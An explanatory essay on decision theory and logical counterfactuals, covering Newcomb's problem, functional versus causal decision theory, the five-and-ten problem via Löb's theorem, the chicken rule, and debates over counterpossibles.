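The computer scientist John Bell uses gaps more directly. His worlds are partial, so a sentence can be true, false or undefined in one of them. He takes "undefined" to mean that the sentence's truth value is either irrelevant or would take too much of the available resources to establish. One world is above another if it contains more information, and a sentence that is true or false in one world keeps that value in every world above it.

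If A is undefined in a world, we evaluate A > C by moving up to the closest worlds where A is true and checking whether C is true there. If A is false, it stays false as we move up, so we first move down to the closest worlds where A is no longer false, and then up from there to worlds where it is true.

Bell orders the worlds so that moving down leaves the history before the supposed event unchanged. Laws then determine what happens next, on the assumption that events succeed and facts persist unless something prevents it. One example is "If Oswald had not killed Kennedy, someone else would have." If Oswald acted alone, we remove the information that he fired, along with its consequences, and add that he didn't succeed. No law introduces another assassin, so Kennedy lives and the counterfactual is false. If someone else also tried to kill Kennedy at the same moment, but Oswald's success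 made the attempt redundant, that attempt is still in the reduced world and succeeds there, so the counterfactual is true.

An agent that has concluded it will take the $5 could use Bell's theory to suppose otherwise. It would remove its taking of the $5 and what follows from it, keep the bills on the table, and work out that it would end up with $10. Partial worlds help here, but time and the laws determine what the agent removes, and the laws in Bell's examples describe what events bring about, not what makes an agent act. If a twin chooses at the same moment, no such law connects the two choices, so the twin still takes the $5 in the supposed situation. A prediction made the day before also stays fixed.

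### Newcomb's problem and the twin

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, concerns how an agent should act when someone has predicted its choice. The agent can take only an opaque box, or take both that box and a clear box containing $1,000. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, put $1 million in the opaque box only if she expected the agent to leave the clear box.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs. An agent and her twin choose in separate rooms, knowing that they reason the same way. The table gives the agent's payoff in both problems.

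| | The predictor expects one box, or the twin cooperates | The predictor expects two boxes, or the twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, or cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes, or defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent that intervenes on its physical act holds the prediction fixed. If the probability that the opaque box is full is q, taking one box is worth $1,000,000q, and taking both is worth $1,000 more. The same reasoning favors defecting against the twin. This is causal decision theory, and its defenders think both conclusions are right. They say the predictor has set up a situation that rewards irrational people.

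Describing the causes without probabilities does not change the result. In Wysocki's version, a man will sin if and only if he is predestined for hell, and no pleasure is worth going there. Under Wysocki's theory, he should still sin, because sinning doesn't cause his damnation.

Under functional decision theory, the agent chooses the output of the mathematical function that her reasoning carries out. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048, and neither affects the other. Someone who imagines only one of them showing a different answer is imagining a broken calculator. So when the agent supposes that her function returns "take one box", she also supposes that the predictor's model of it does. Taking one box is then worth 99% of $1 million, or $990,000, and taking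 both is worth $11,000. Cooperating with the twin is worth $1 million, and defecting is worth $1,000.

Conditioning on the act gives these figures as well. The two methods differ when a correlation has nothing to do with the agent's reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares use a case in which a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer, while only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. Smoking is harmless and worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1 million. If smoking were a perfect sign of the lesion, conditioning would value smoking at $11,000 and abstaining at $990,000, as in Newcomb's problem. Functional decision theory recommends smoking, because the lesion does not compute or predict the agent's decision and so stays the same whatever her function returns. For the same reason, an agent following the theory refuses to pay the researcher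 who knows about the scandal, as the copies test requires.

### The same intervention with different arrows

A diagram of a causal model has an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, add a variable for the rule that produces each decision. Let D be the decision, R the decision rule, U the payoff, and do(D = d) the intervention that sets D to d. When there is nothing to observe first, the three theories calculate these expected values:

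- Conditioning on the act: E[U | D = d]
- Causal decision theory: E[U | do(D = d)]
- Functional decision theory: E[U | do(R = r)]

In Newcomb's problem, R influences both the decision D and the prediction. Setting D cuts it off from R, so the prediction doesn't change. Setting R changes both D and the prediction. All the arrows represent ordinary physical causation, because the predictor studied the agent's disposition before filling the box.

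In the twin case, however, the same intervention gives opposite advice depending on the diagram. The agent and the twin have the same source code, which a computer turns into a decision rule for each of them. In one diagram, arrows run from the code to both rules. Setting the agent's rule doesn't change the twin's, so defecting looks better by $1,000. Another diagram has an arrow from the agent's rule to the twin's, because whatever the code implies for one it must imply for the other. Setting the agent's rule then changes both, so cooperating is better. MacDermott and colleagues call this a logical, rather than physical, notion of causation.

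They also separate this issue from functional decision theory's practice of ignoring what the agent has observed when comparing rules. Suppose that both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1 million in the larger one if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing the million. Causal decision theory and conditioning recommend taking both boxes, since the agent can see what is in them, while functional decision theory recommends taking only the larger one. The logical arrow doesn't affect these recommendations, and a version of causal decision theory that chose a rule before looking would also take one box.

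Soares and Fallenstein point out that causal decision theory would sometimes recommend abandoning itself. An agent that is about to be copied, and will then play the prisoner's dilemma against its copy, does better if it first reprograms itself to cooperate, because the copy inherits the change. After the copying, causal decision theory no longer recommends reprogramming, because changing one program has no physical effect on the other. The agent's goals and the payoffs are the same throughout, although a defender can answer that the situation has changed.

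### What else changes with the output

If the agent's function in fact returns "defect", then it is mathematically false that it returns "cooperate". Supposing that it does means changing other mathematical facts too, and Soares and Fallenstein admit that nobody has a satisfactory rule for which ones. They do not know how to represent logical relations in a diagram or how to work out the effects of changing one.

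Even finding the copies is hard. The twin's program could be written in a different programming language, or someone could have disguised it. An exact copy is also the simplest case. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite the rest of the time. With the payoffs in the table, cooperating should be worth $800,000, and defecting should be worth 0.8 × $1,000 + 0.2 × $1,001,000, or $201,000. Getting these figures requires a diagram with arrows to the opponent's act from both the agent's algorithm and a source of chance. We can draw those arrows because the description of the case mentions both influences, but an agent that had only the opponent's code would have to discover them.

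Many programs neither copy the agent nor refer to it. For example, a program might print "defect" only because its author typed that word. Even if its output matches the agent's, it obviously should not change when the agent supposes that it cooperates, whereas the output of a line-by-line translation of the agent's program should. The answer is less clear for programs that weigh the same considerations in a different order, weigh one more, or predict the agent with a rough rule of thumb. Functional decision theory has to specify which of these outputs change, and the instruction to choose the output of one's function does not do so.

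### Schwarz's objections

Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He objects both to the theory's advice and to this gap.

Schwarz's main example is blackmail. You have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and you can keep it secret by paying the blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and you are certain nothing like this will happen to you again. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse, because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane, since you are already being blackmailed and "not being blackmailed isn't on the table".

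Whether refusing is the better policy depends on how often the blackmailer threatens refusers by mistake. Suppose that ruin would cost you $1 million and that the blackmailer always threatens people who would pay. A policy of paying then costs $1. A policy of refusing costs, on average, $1 million multiplied by the chance that the blackmailer threatens a refuser by mistake, so it is better only if that chance is below one in a million. A blackmailer that accurate threatens almost no refusers, but a refuser who is threatened loses $1 million to save $1.

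In the comments under Schwarz's post, one defender of functional decision theory argues that the situations in which it does worse are logically impossible if the predictor is perfect, and otherwise less likely than those in which it does better. A reader quotes another defender, who says that the person receiving the threat may be only a hypothetical version of the agent in the blackmailer's reasoning, so the decision to refuse helps to determine whether the threat is ever real. Schwarz replies that his cases involve fallible predictors, so they are possible, and that he is certain he is not hypothetical. He agrees that selfish agents who follow the theory often do better on average. But he thinks a better test is which choice gives the better result in each decision problem, however the agent came to face it. He concedes that he cannot prove this to someone who disagrees.

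Defenders compare policies before any threat arrives, while Schwarz compares acts afterwards. This dispute about timing doesn't arise in the twin dilemma, because neither player observes anything before choosing. There the two sides disagree about whether the twin's choice should vary with the agent's. Schwarz would hold it fixed, and he suggests that anyone who wants cooperative agents should build ones that care about others. A player who minds her twin's losses as much as her own has reason to cooperate under causal decision theory too.

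In another of Schwarz's cases, functional decision theory may give too much weight to a correlation. A man is deciding whether to have children, which would make him miserable, though he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, so it recommends having them. A defender answers that if every ancestor had faced this choice for these reasons, the chain could never have started. But Schwarz's case requires only that the father probably faced it.

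Schwarz also worries about the gap concerning logical facts. If an agent accepts everything that follows from a false supposition, as mathematicians do, it can again conclude anything about its payoff. If it instead stays certain of basic arithmetic while supposing that its function returns something else, its beliefs violate the laws of probability, because arithmetic implies that the supposition is false. It is also unclear whether changing the function's output in one decision problem should change its output in others. Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that takes one box. That supposition could be true, so possible worlds can represent it.

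### Where the arrows come from

We can set a program's output to 10 in a causal model without contradiction, even if the model includes how the program computes its output, because the intervention deletes the equation that determines the output. Suppose the program adds a = 2 and b = 3 and returns the result, so that its output is o = a + b = 5. Setting o to 10 deletes the equation o = a + b. The model then contains a = 2, b = 3 and o = 10, with no equation left for them to violate. A smaller model that has a variable for the output but leaves out the computation would also avoid the contradiction, but leaving it out is unnecessary.

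If we add the twin, whose machine performs the same addition with its own variables and equation, setting o to 10 leaves the twin's output at 5. With a single variable for both outputs, both would change to 10. The less detailed model gives the agent the right value for the $10 bill, and the more detailed one gives $0, although all its equations are true. Omitting detail helps here only because whoever built the less detailed model already knew that the two machines compute the same function. Someone could just as easily merge the outputs of two unrelated programs that both happen to return 5, and the model would be equally complete.

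An agent can look for evidence about physical arrows. MacDermott and colleagues describe how one could estimate an act's effects by finding similar agents, randomly assigning each an act and recording the results, as long as no predictor could have foreseen the assignment. No experiment, however, can make a fixed function return a different output for the same input. An engineer can edit the source file that both twins run and see both outputs change, but the edited file computes a different function.

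An agent could settle for supposing that the shared file was different, which resembles Schwarz's suggestion. This is possible in the ordinary sense, and an experiment can support it. It covers a predictor who reads the file, but not an independently written program that computes the same function. The agent would also have to decide which of the many files that return 10 to suppose, which raises the problem of closeness again.

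If the agent has the text of both programs, though, it may not need anyone to draw the arrow. It could try to prove that the programs always return the same output, and then prove what it would receive for each output it could return.

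## When the agent can prove what it will do

An agent that has the text of its own program and of its environment could choose by proof alone. For each act, it would look for a proof of a sentence like "if I take this act, I get this much", and then take the act with the best result. Vladimir Slepnev proposed such an agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, where a function called world() calls another called agent() and returns a payoff. The agent doesn't need causal arrows or a ranking of worlds. If its environment contains a copy of its program, it may be able to prove that the copy is there.

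Demski and Garrabrant write the five-and-ten problem as two programs, a universe U and an agent A, each of which can refer to the other's text.

```
U():
    if A() = 10: return 10
    if A() = 5:  return 5

A():
    spend a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form
        "(if A() = 5 then U() = x) and (if A() = 10 then U() = y)"
        where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10
    if the search finds a proof with x > y: return 5
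    otherwise: return 10
```

The agent receives the value of whichever bill it takes, $5 or $10. It takes the $10 unless it finds a proof that the $5 is better. If its search for a proof is long enough, it always takes the $5, even though the $5 is not better.

### Löb's theorem

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns formal systems that can express arithmetic, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Let □P mean "P is provable in the system". Then:

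If the system proves □P → P, it proves P.

The theorem shows that a consistent system can prove □P → P only for sentences P that it also proves. It therefore can't prove □P → P for every P, even though this only states that a proof of P can be trusted. For example, a system that proved "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" would also prove that 0 = 1.

The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself. Gödel's techniques let us construct L so that the system proves that L is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Assume that the system proves □P → P.

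1. If L is provable, then so is □L → P, which is equivalent to L. The system can also verify the proof of L, so □L is provable. Together these make P provable. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □P.
2. Combining this with □P → P, the system proves □L → P.
3. This is equivalent to L, so the system proves L.
4. Since L has a proof, the system proves □L. With step 2, it proves P.

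### Why the agent takes the $5

Let S be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". The agent's mistake comes from the following argument.

1. Suppose S is provable.
2. Then the agent's search finds a proof with x > y, so the agent returns 5.
3. The universe therefore returns 5, which makes the first half of S true.
4. Since the agent returns 5, "A() = 10" is false. A false antecedent implies everything, so the second half of S is also true.
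5. So if S is provable, S is true. Steps 2 to 4 use only the text of the two programs, so the system can prove □S → S.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves S.
7. The agent finds a proof of S, or of another sentence with x > y, and returns 5.

Everything the system has proved is true. In logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false or Q is true, so once the agent takes the $5, "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" and "if A() = 10 then U() = 10" are both true. The agent can also prove the accurate values, $5 and $10, but that proof doesn't change its choice because x is not greater than y. The mistake was to use a logical "if" to answer a question about what would happen if the agent took the $10.

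Demski and Garrabrant call the agent's proof spurious. More generally, a spurious counterfactual is an unfavorable verdict on an act, and the verdict holds only because the agent does not take that act. Thinking longer does not help this agent, since it takes the $5 only if it searches long enough to find the proof.

The program acts only on proofs that favour the $5, but Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that acts on the first proof it finds, whichever bill that proof favours. If this agent checks short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the accurate values can be proved from the universe's code in a few lines. But if the universe performs a long calculation before it pays out the $10, a spurious proof may be shorter than an accurate one, because only the accurate proof has to work through the calculation.

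Slepnev had described this danger in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, posted under the forum name cousin_it (2012). In the example, an agent receives a proof from a separate search program, checks that it is valid, and takes whichever act it shows to be best. The program searches only for a proof that favours the worse act. Löb's theorem guarantees that it will find one, so it can lead the agent to the worse act with a valid proof. If the long calculation instead ends in a payoff of 0, the same kind of spurious proof can lead the agent to the better act, so choosing the right bill does not show that an agent's reasoning is sound.

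### When comparing acts goes wrong

Fallenstein explains in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* that the problem arises when an agent compares acts. Suppose an agent wants at least $7 and takes a bill only after proving "if I take this bill, I get at least $7". The antecedent is true of the bill it takes, so the agent never relies on a conditional about a bill it leaves behind. But someone has to choose the threshold, and with a threshold of $3 the agent might take the $5 bill. An agent that abandons a default act only for a provably better one has to compare acts, so it is vulnerable to the problem again. The program above is such an agent, and its default is to take the $10.

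*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) works out which act a comparing agent will take. The agent can consult an oracle, a hypothetical device that immediately reports whether a sentence is provable. For each bill, it goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one for which "if I take this bill, I get this payoff" is provable. It then takes the bill with the higher recorded payoff. We can assume it takes the $10 if they tie.

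Suppose the agent checks $5 first for the $5 bill and $0 first for the $10 bill. If it is provable that the agent won't take the $10, then "if I take the $10, I get $0" is also provable. The agent records $0 for the $10 bill and $5 for the $5 bill, and takes the $5. So if "the agent won't take the $10" is provable, it is true, and Löb's theorem makes it provable. This argument relies on the order of the search as well as the rest of the program. Applying Benson-Tilsen's theorem to three search orders gives these results:

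| First payoff checked for the $5 bill | First payoff checked for the $10 bill | Payoffs recorded for the two bills | Bill taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0 | $5 and $0 | $5 |
| $0 | $0 | $0 and $10 | $10 |
| $11 | $11 | $5 and $10 | $10 |

With the second order, the agent takes the right bill but records the wrong value for the other one. With the third, it starts with $11, a payoff that neither bill could bring. If it could prove that it won't take a certain bill, it would record $11 for that bill and take it, so the system would have proved something false. If the system proves only truths, no such proof exists, and the agent records the accurate values. Benson-Tilsen shows that an agent of this kind is guaranteed to take the best act, whatever the acts are worth, only if it starts its search at or above the highest possible payoff.

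Vladimir Nesov had already proposed an explicit rule with the same effect. Before doing anything else, the agent checks whether it can prove that it won't take some act, and if it can, it immediately takes that act. People call this "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule. It keeps the agent from proving that it won't take an act, so a false antecedent can't produce a spurious value.

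Benson-Tilsen is not fully satisfied with this rule, because the agent deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule doesn't carry over easily to agents that use probabilities, since having the agent take any act to which it assigns probability zero might only ensure that it assigns each act an infinitesimal probability, smaller than any positive real number.

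### Uncertainty and forced exploration

An agent can never be quite sure that its hardware will run its program correctly, but Demski and Garrabrant argue that this uncertainty doesn't remove the problem. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake when it reasons about that case. Suppose it finds a spurious proof that the $10 bill is worth nothing in that case, and uses the correct values in the remaining 5%. Then it values the $10 bill at 0.05 × $10 = $0.50 and the $5 bill at $5, so it takes the $5. Uncertainty about its hardware also brings back the cosmic ray problem, in which the $10 bill looks bad because the agent takes it only when damaged by a cosmic ray.

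The agent could replace the spurious value with one based on evidence by trying each act at unpredictable moments, which Demski and Garrabrant call epsilon-exploration. If the agent could predict these moments, it could treat them as a special case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. One way to prevent this, similar to the chicken rule, is to have the agent take a different act whenever it is too sure of what it will do.

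Unpredictability also limits what the agent can learn. A random theft could not reveal to the would-be security guard what a policy of stealing would lead to, and an agent with a twin has the same problem. Suppose the agent and its twin usually take the $5, each takes the $10 at random in 1% of rounds, and both get nothing when their choices differ. When the agent takes the $10, the twin also takes it only 1% of the time, so the agent averages 10 cents. When the agent takes the $5, it averages $4.95. The agent therefore learns from exploration to keep taking the $5, even though both would get $10 if their shared program returned 10.

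If the copies shared a source of randomness, they would explore together and the agent would learn the right values. But in the comments under the 2012 post, cousin_it objects that giving every copy the same random source amounts to telling the agent where its copies are. If each copy has its own source, a random change in one copy is no evidence about what the others will do.

### Leaving out the agent's program

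The argument that led the agent to take the $5 used the agent's program to get from "S is provable" to "the agent returns 5". So we consider a partial situation that contains the universe's rule but not the agent's program. It settles that taking the $5 pays $5, taking the $10 pays $10, and the agent takes one or the other. In this situation, A() is only a label for the number the agent returns.

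If we suppose that A() = 5, it follows that U() = 5, and if we suppose instead that A() = 10, it follows that U() = 10. Neither supposition contradicts anything in the situation, so we can't derive a payoff of $0 for either bill. Step 2 of the argument fails because nothing in the situation connects the existence of a proof with what the agent returns. The agent gets the right values, $5 and $10, even if its actual program returns 5.

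If a program returns 5, no possible situation makes "this program returns 10" true. The partial situation avoids this problem because it doesn't specify which program is running. But then the supposition is no longer about the agent's own program, since any program that returns 10 would satisfy it.

We could get the same values from total worlds by considering many worlds with the same universe rule but a different program in the agent's place. Each would be complete and consistent. The partial situation is smaller and easier to store, which matters to an embedded agent, but the values improve because we let the program vary.

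### A universe with a rewritten copy

Now suppose that the universe contains a second program, B.

```
U():
    if A() = 10 and B() = 10: return 10
    if A() = 5 and B() = 5:   return 5
    otherwise: return 0
```

B is the agent's program with its variables renamed and its lines reordered, and the universe's code includes B's full text. A situation that contains the universe's rule therefore contains B, even if we leave out the text labelled A. If B returns 5 and the agent can prove this, then supposing A() = 10 gives a payoff of $0, and supposing A() = 5 gives $5. The agent takes the $5, which is consistent with its copy doing the same. If B returned 10, the same reasoning would lead both to take the $10, so the method doesn't favour the better outcome.

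Leaving out the agent's program does not remove the information about what the agent will do, because B contains the same information. If proving B's output would take too long, the agent can conclude only that each bill will bring either its full value or nothing.

We could add the fact that A() and B() are equal. But if the situation still includes B's text, the agent can use this fact to work out its own output. If B returns 5, supposing that A() = 10 then leads to a contradiction, from which any payoff follows. To get the right values, we have to keep the fact that the outputs are equal and leave out the text of both programs. Supposing A() = 10 then implies B() = 10 and a payoff of $10, while supposing A() = 5 implies a payoff of $5.

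Someone has to compare the two programs, find that their outputs are equal, and then remove both from the situation. The comparison is easy here, but no method can decide for every pair of programs whether they always return the same output.

An agent that keeps both texts and follows the chicken rule can do better. If it can prove from the texts that A() and B() are equal, it can prove that taking the $10 brings $10, even if nobody has told it that B is a copy. Benson-Tilsen gives this as a reason for studying agents that reason about their own program. In simple universes, an agent could instead substitute each possible policy for itself and prove what each would earn, but it wouldn't be using logic to recognise its copies. In this example, giving the agent complete information and restricting what it can prove works better than leaving information out.

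### Erasing information about the agent

Several proposals avoid spurious counterfactuals by leaving out information or limiting how the agent can use it. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (Chris_Leong, 2019) argues that a decision problem makes sense only if more than one choice is consistent with what we assume about the agent. If a complete description of the agent allows only one choice, Leong proposes erasing part of the description until other choices become possible. Leong calls the resulting consistent alternatives raw counterfactuals.

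In the five-and-ten problem, erasing the program is not enough if the agent still knows that it always maximizes its payoff, because it can then work out that it takes the $10. Leong therefore erases everything except that the agent takes the $5 with some probability p and the $10 otherwise. Its expected payoff is

5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p,

which is highest when p is 0. This blocks the argument at step 2, where the agent's program determines its choice.

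Deciding what to erase is harder when choices follow one another. In another of Leong's examples, an agent first faces Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. If it takes one box, it can later choose between $1,000 and $2,000, and if it takes two, it can later choose between nothing and $10 million. If we erase the fact that the agent maximizes its payoff, it might take two boxes and then choose nothing, so taking two boxes no longer has a definite value. Leong solves this by comparing plans that cover every choice. The best plan is to take two boxes and then the $10 million.

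The person analysing the problem decides what to erase. Leong gives examples but no general rule, and calls the work mainly informal. The proposal also requires anything that depends on the agent's program, such as a prediction, to change when the program does. In the universe with B, someone would still have to recognise that B is a copy. Leong regards the chicken rule as a trick for making an agent act as if it had forgotten something. But an agent with the chicken rule still has the information it needs to recognise B, which an agent that had really forgotten its program would lack.

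### Using the program only after acting

Jessica Taylor proposes modeling the choice in linear logic, which treats some premises as resources that a proof uses up. For example, a vending machine might turn $1 into a candy bar or a gumball, but the same dollar can't buy both. In Taylor's model, the agent has one "start" resource, which it can use to take either the $5 or the $10. Either act also produces a token that records what the agent did, and from this token the agent can infer that its program returned the matching answer.

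The model therefore includes the fact that the agent's act matches its program's output, but the agent can use this fact only after it acts. This blocks step 2 of the argument, which uses the program to determine the act in advance. Whoever writes the model's rules chooses this restriction. Taylor treats facts about the program's output as ordinary, reusable facts, so once the agent has acted, it can also use them to infer what a copy returned.

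The restriction would not work for a program that had to answer after a fixed number of steps, because the agent could run the program that long and learn its answer before acting. Embedded agents often face such deadlines. Suppose the agent were sure in advance that its program returns 5. Assuming that it takes the $10 would then produce a contradiction, from which it could prove that it would receive $1 million. An agent that maximizes the payoff it can guarantee would therefore take the $10, so its expectation of the $5 could not have been correct. This resembles the chicken rule. But an agent that considered the worst payoff it could prove might avoid the $10, which would make its expectation correct.

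In *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, Leong argues that avoiding the five-and-ten problem is weak evidence for a theory, because spurious counterfactuals arise when we use a logical "if" in place of a counterfactual one, and most systems that don't do this will avoid them. Taylor replies that the model was mainly meant to combine real choices with the fact that a particular program determines them, and adds that conditioning on an act also fails in the five-and-ten problem. Leong agrees that the problem is broader than it had seemed, but still thinks only certain systems are vulnerable to it.

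### Supposing different source code

Taylor (2020), in *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, imagines a robot that reads its source code, takes an action, and later confirms that the code always leads to that action in those circumstances. One view Taylor considers is counterfactual nonrealism, which holds that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had acted otherwise. While deciding, the agent doesn't know what it will do and can ask what each action would logically imply. Afterwards, it may be able to prove what it was going to do, which makes every conditional about the other action trivially true. Agents that have computed different amounts can therefore disagree about whether a choice was good. Spurious counterfactuals also remain possible if the agent becomes sure of its action too early.

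Taylor prefers another answer, policy-dependent source code. If the robot had acted differently, it would have had different code, and would have read that code when it looked. If an agent proves that its actual code returns 5 and then supposes that it takes the $10, it also supposes that its code is different, so the proof doesn't contradict the supposition. This removes the false antecedent in step 4, so Taylor thinks the agent doesn't need the chicken rule. The supposition is consistent and can describe a total world, so this solution doesn't require incomplete situations.

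The agent still needs to decide which other code it would have had and what else would have been different, since the programmers might have had a reason to type something else. A commenter under the post considers an agent that has learned that going left always pays $10. A program that goes right after the same experience might be most likely to exist in an unusual world where going right pays $100. The agent could then go right because of a payoff unrelated to its actual choice.

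The commenter suggests that this could happen repeatedly. Some programs might go left except for one turn in every N, when they go right. If one in ten of these programs belongs to a world with very high rewards, one such program with N near 10 will probably look attractive, so the agent might never learn to go left more than about 90% of the time. The commenter admits that this argument is loose. Taylor agrees that unusual worlds could be a problem, but finds it even stranger to suppose that a perfect maximizer's code returns the worse act. The theory is not fully worked out, but Taylor expects it to avoid the contradictions that come from supposing that fixed code returns a different answer.

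### Replacing the agent

A proposal on the forum LessWrong makes the substitution more precise. When an agent considers taking the $10, it creates a modified agent that always takes the $10 in this situation and otherwise follows the original program. It then proves what the universe would pay this modified agent. The modified agent returns 10 immediately, so "it returns 10" is true, and the universe pays $10. The original agent never supposes that its own program returns 10, so it avoids the false antecedent in step 4.

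For this to work, the universe must be a function that takes an agent as input, and whoever writes the function decides where that agent appears. If the universe runs its input agent in two places, replacing the agent changes both. But if the universe's code contains B as separate text, replacing the agent A leaves B unchanged, and A gets nothing when their choices differ. A reader of the proposal observes that this replacement is essentially a causal intervention on the act.

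The replacement also loses information about why the agent acts as it does. Suppose the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a program that cooperates only if the agent's cooperation depends on its own. A modified agent that always cooperates doesn't meet this condition, so the program defects. The original agent then concludes that cooperating would be a mistake and defects, although two agents that responded to each other's programs could have cooperated.

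### Where to draw the boundary

In all these examples, someone has already labelled the agent's program and its output, but the physical world has no such labels. Suppose the world is a grid of cells that change according to simple rules, as in the Game of Life, and that some of the cells form a computer running the agent's program. To replace that program with another, we would first have to decide which cells belong to the agent and which to its environment. We would also have to find any other group of cells that runs the same program in a different form.

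Soares and Fallenstein describe a case in which a boundary that seemed clear was wrong. An experimenter's algorithm was supposed to evolve a circuit that produced an oscillating signal. Instead, the evolved circuit used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. A description that included only the intended circuit would have left out the source of its output. The boundary is also unclear if an agent spreads its computation across several machines, some of which also run other programs.

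Drawing a simple boundary can remove facts that the agent needs. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that could overheat, and whose acts require different amounts of computation. If we treat its act as a single variable and leave out its transistors, we may also leave out the effect of a long calculation on its temperature. The agent would then ignore the risk of overheating when it chooses an act. Putting the transistors back would restore this information, but might also let the agent work out which act it will take.

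Demski and Garrabrant don't think it is enough to call counterfactuals subjective or invented, because that doesn't explain what intelligent agents do when they compare their options. But comparing different agents in the five-and-ten problem already requires a universe "with a hole for the agent", and most of the difficulty is in making that hole.

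## Supposing that a logical fact were otherwise

Suppose an agent can bet on the ten-billionth decimal digit of pi, which it hasn't calculated. It can ask what it would win if the digit were 7 without contradicting anything it knows. It can work out its winnings for each of the ten possible digits and weight them by how likely it thinks each digit is. But it can't get those weights from ordinary probability theory, which gives the true digit a probability of 1 from the start.

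Suppose the agent has divided 91 by 7 and got exactly 13, so it knows that 91 is not prime. If it then asks what would be true if 91 were prime, it is supposing something it has already refuted. Better weights can't help, because the supposition has a probability of zero.

A claim about the agent's own choice can start as an open question and become a known falsehood. While the agent is still deliberating, "my program returns 10" is like a claim about an unknown digit of pi. Once the agent has proved that its program returns 5, the same claim is like "91 is prime". Philosophers have mostly studied suppositions that everyone knows to be false, while researchers on logical uncertainty have mostly studied claims that nobody has settled. An embedded agent may need to reason about both kinds.

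### Whether every counterpossible is true

A counterpossible is a counterfactual whose antecedent could not have been true. Counterlogicals are the kind whose antecedents contradict logic or mathematics. Under the closest-worlds theory, every counterpossible is true because no possible world could make it false. Vacuists accept this result and non-vacuists reject it.

Daniel Nolan's example against vacuism is about Thomas Hobbes, who wrongly thought he had squared the circle. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* recounts, Nolan considers the claim that sick children in the South American mountains would have cared if Hobbes had secretly squared the circle. This looks false, because the children could not have known and had more urgent worries. The opposite claim, that they would not have cared, looks true, but vacuists have to accept both claims.

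Williamson, in *Counterpossibles*, defends vacuism with an argument that doesn't mention closeness. Suppose that the truth of A > C depends only on which possible worlds make A true, and which of those also make C true. If A is impossible, no possible world makes it true, so all counterpossibles must have the same truth value. And "if A were true, A would be true" is surely true even when A is impossible, so all counterpossibles are true.

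His other main argument uses the proof that there is no largest prime. We suppose that there is one, p, multiply the whole numbers from 1 to p, and add 1. Dividing the result by any prime up to p leaves a remainder of 1. If p were the largest prime, no prime would divide this number, so it would itself be prime. But it is larger than p, so it would also be composite. The proof therefore uses two counterpossibles with the same antecedent and contradictory consequents, and both seem true. Non-vacuists who evaluate impossible suppositions in situations where ordinary reasoning fails risk making one of them false.

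Williamson thinks the sentence about the sick children seems false because people use a rule of thumb. Once they accept "if A, then C", they reject "if A, then not C" without checking whether A is possible. The rule works whenever A is possible, as it usually is in ordinary life. He compares this to our reaction to "Every dolphin in Oxford has arms and legs", which seems false but is true in standard logic because there are no dolphins in Oxford. Logicians took centuries to get used to that. Non-vacuists must also allow exceptions to the rule, because "if A were both true and not true, A would be true" and "if A were both true and not true, A would not be true" both seem right.

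Contrary to one objection, vacuism would not have let Andrew Wiles prove Fermat's Last Theorem in one line. Vacuism does count "If Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5" as true. But Williamson replies that a proof can rely only on what someone has already established, and nobody could establish this sentence without first proving the theorem.

Nolan, and later Francesco Berto and Mark Jago, reject Williamson's starting assumption that only possible worlds matter. They can still accept the proof about primes, because a non-vacuist needs only some counterpossibles to be false, and the two in the proof need not be among them. Mathematicians looking for a contradiction hold the rules of arithmetic fixed, so they consider only situations that obey those rules, and both conditionals are true. Someone wondering about Hobbes and the sick children holds other things fixed. Popieluch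 (2018), in *Context-indexed Counterfactuals and Non-vacuous Counterpossibles*, develops suggestions from Berto and Nolan about how context affects the truth of a counterfactual. This answers the argument from mathematics but makes the theory depend heavily on context.

Non-vacuists also point to science, as in Matthias Jenny's example from the theory of computation. No program can decide which formulas of first-order logic are valid or which programs eventually halt. Yet "if a program could decide validity, a program could decide halting" seems true and informative, because there is a method for turning questions about halting into questions about validity. "If a program could decide validity, a program could decide every truth of arithmetic" seems false, because no such method exists for arithmetic. A vacuist can restate the contrast without counterpossibles, as a fact about which problems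 reduce to which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a study by McLoone and colleagues (2023) in which trained biologists largely agreed about a class of counterpossibles. That suggests these judgments are fairly stable, though a shared habit of ignoring impossibility could also produce agreement.

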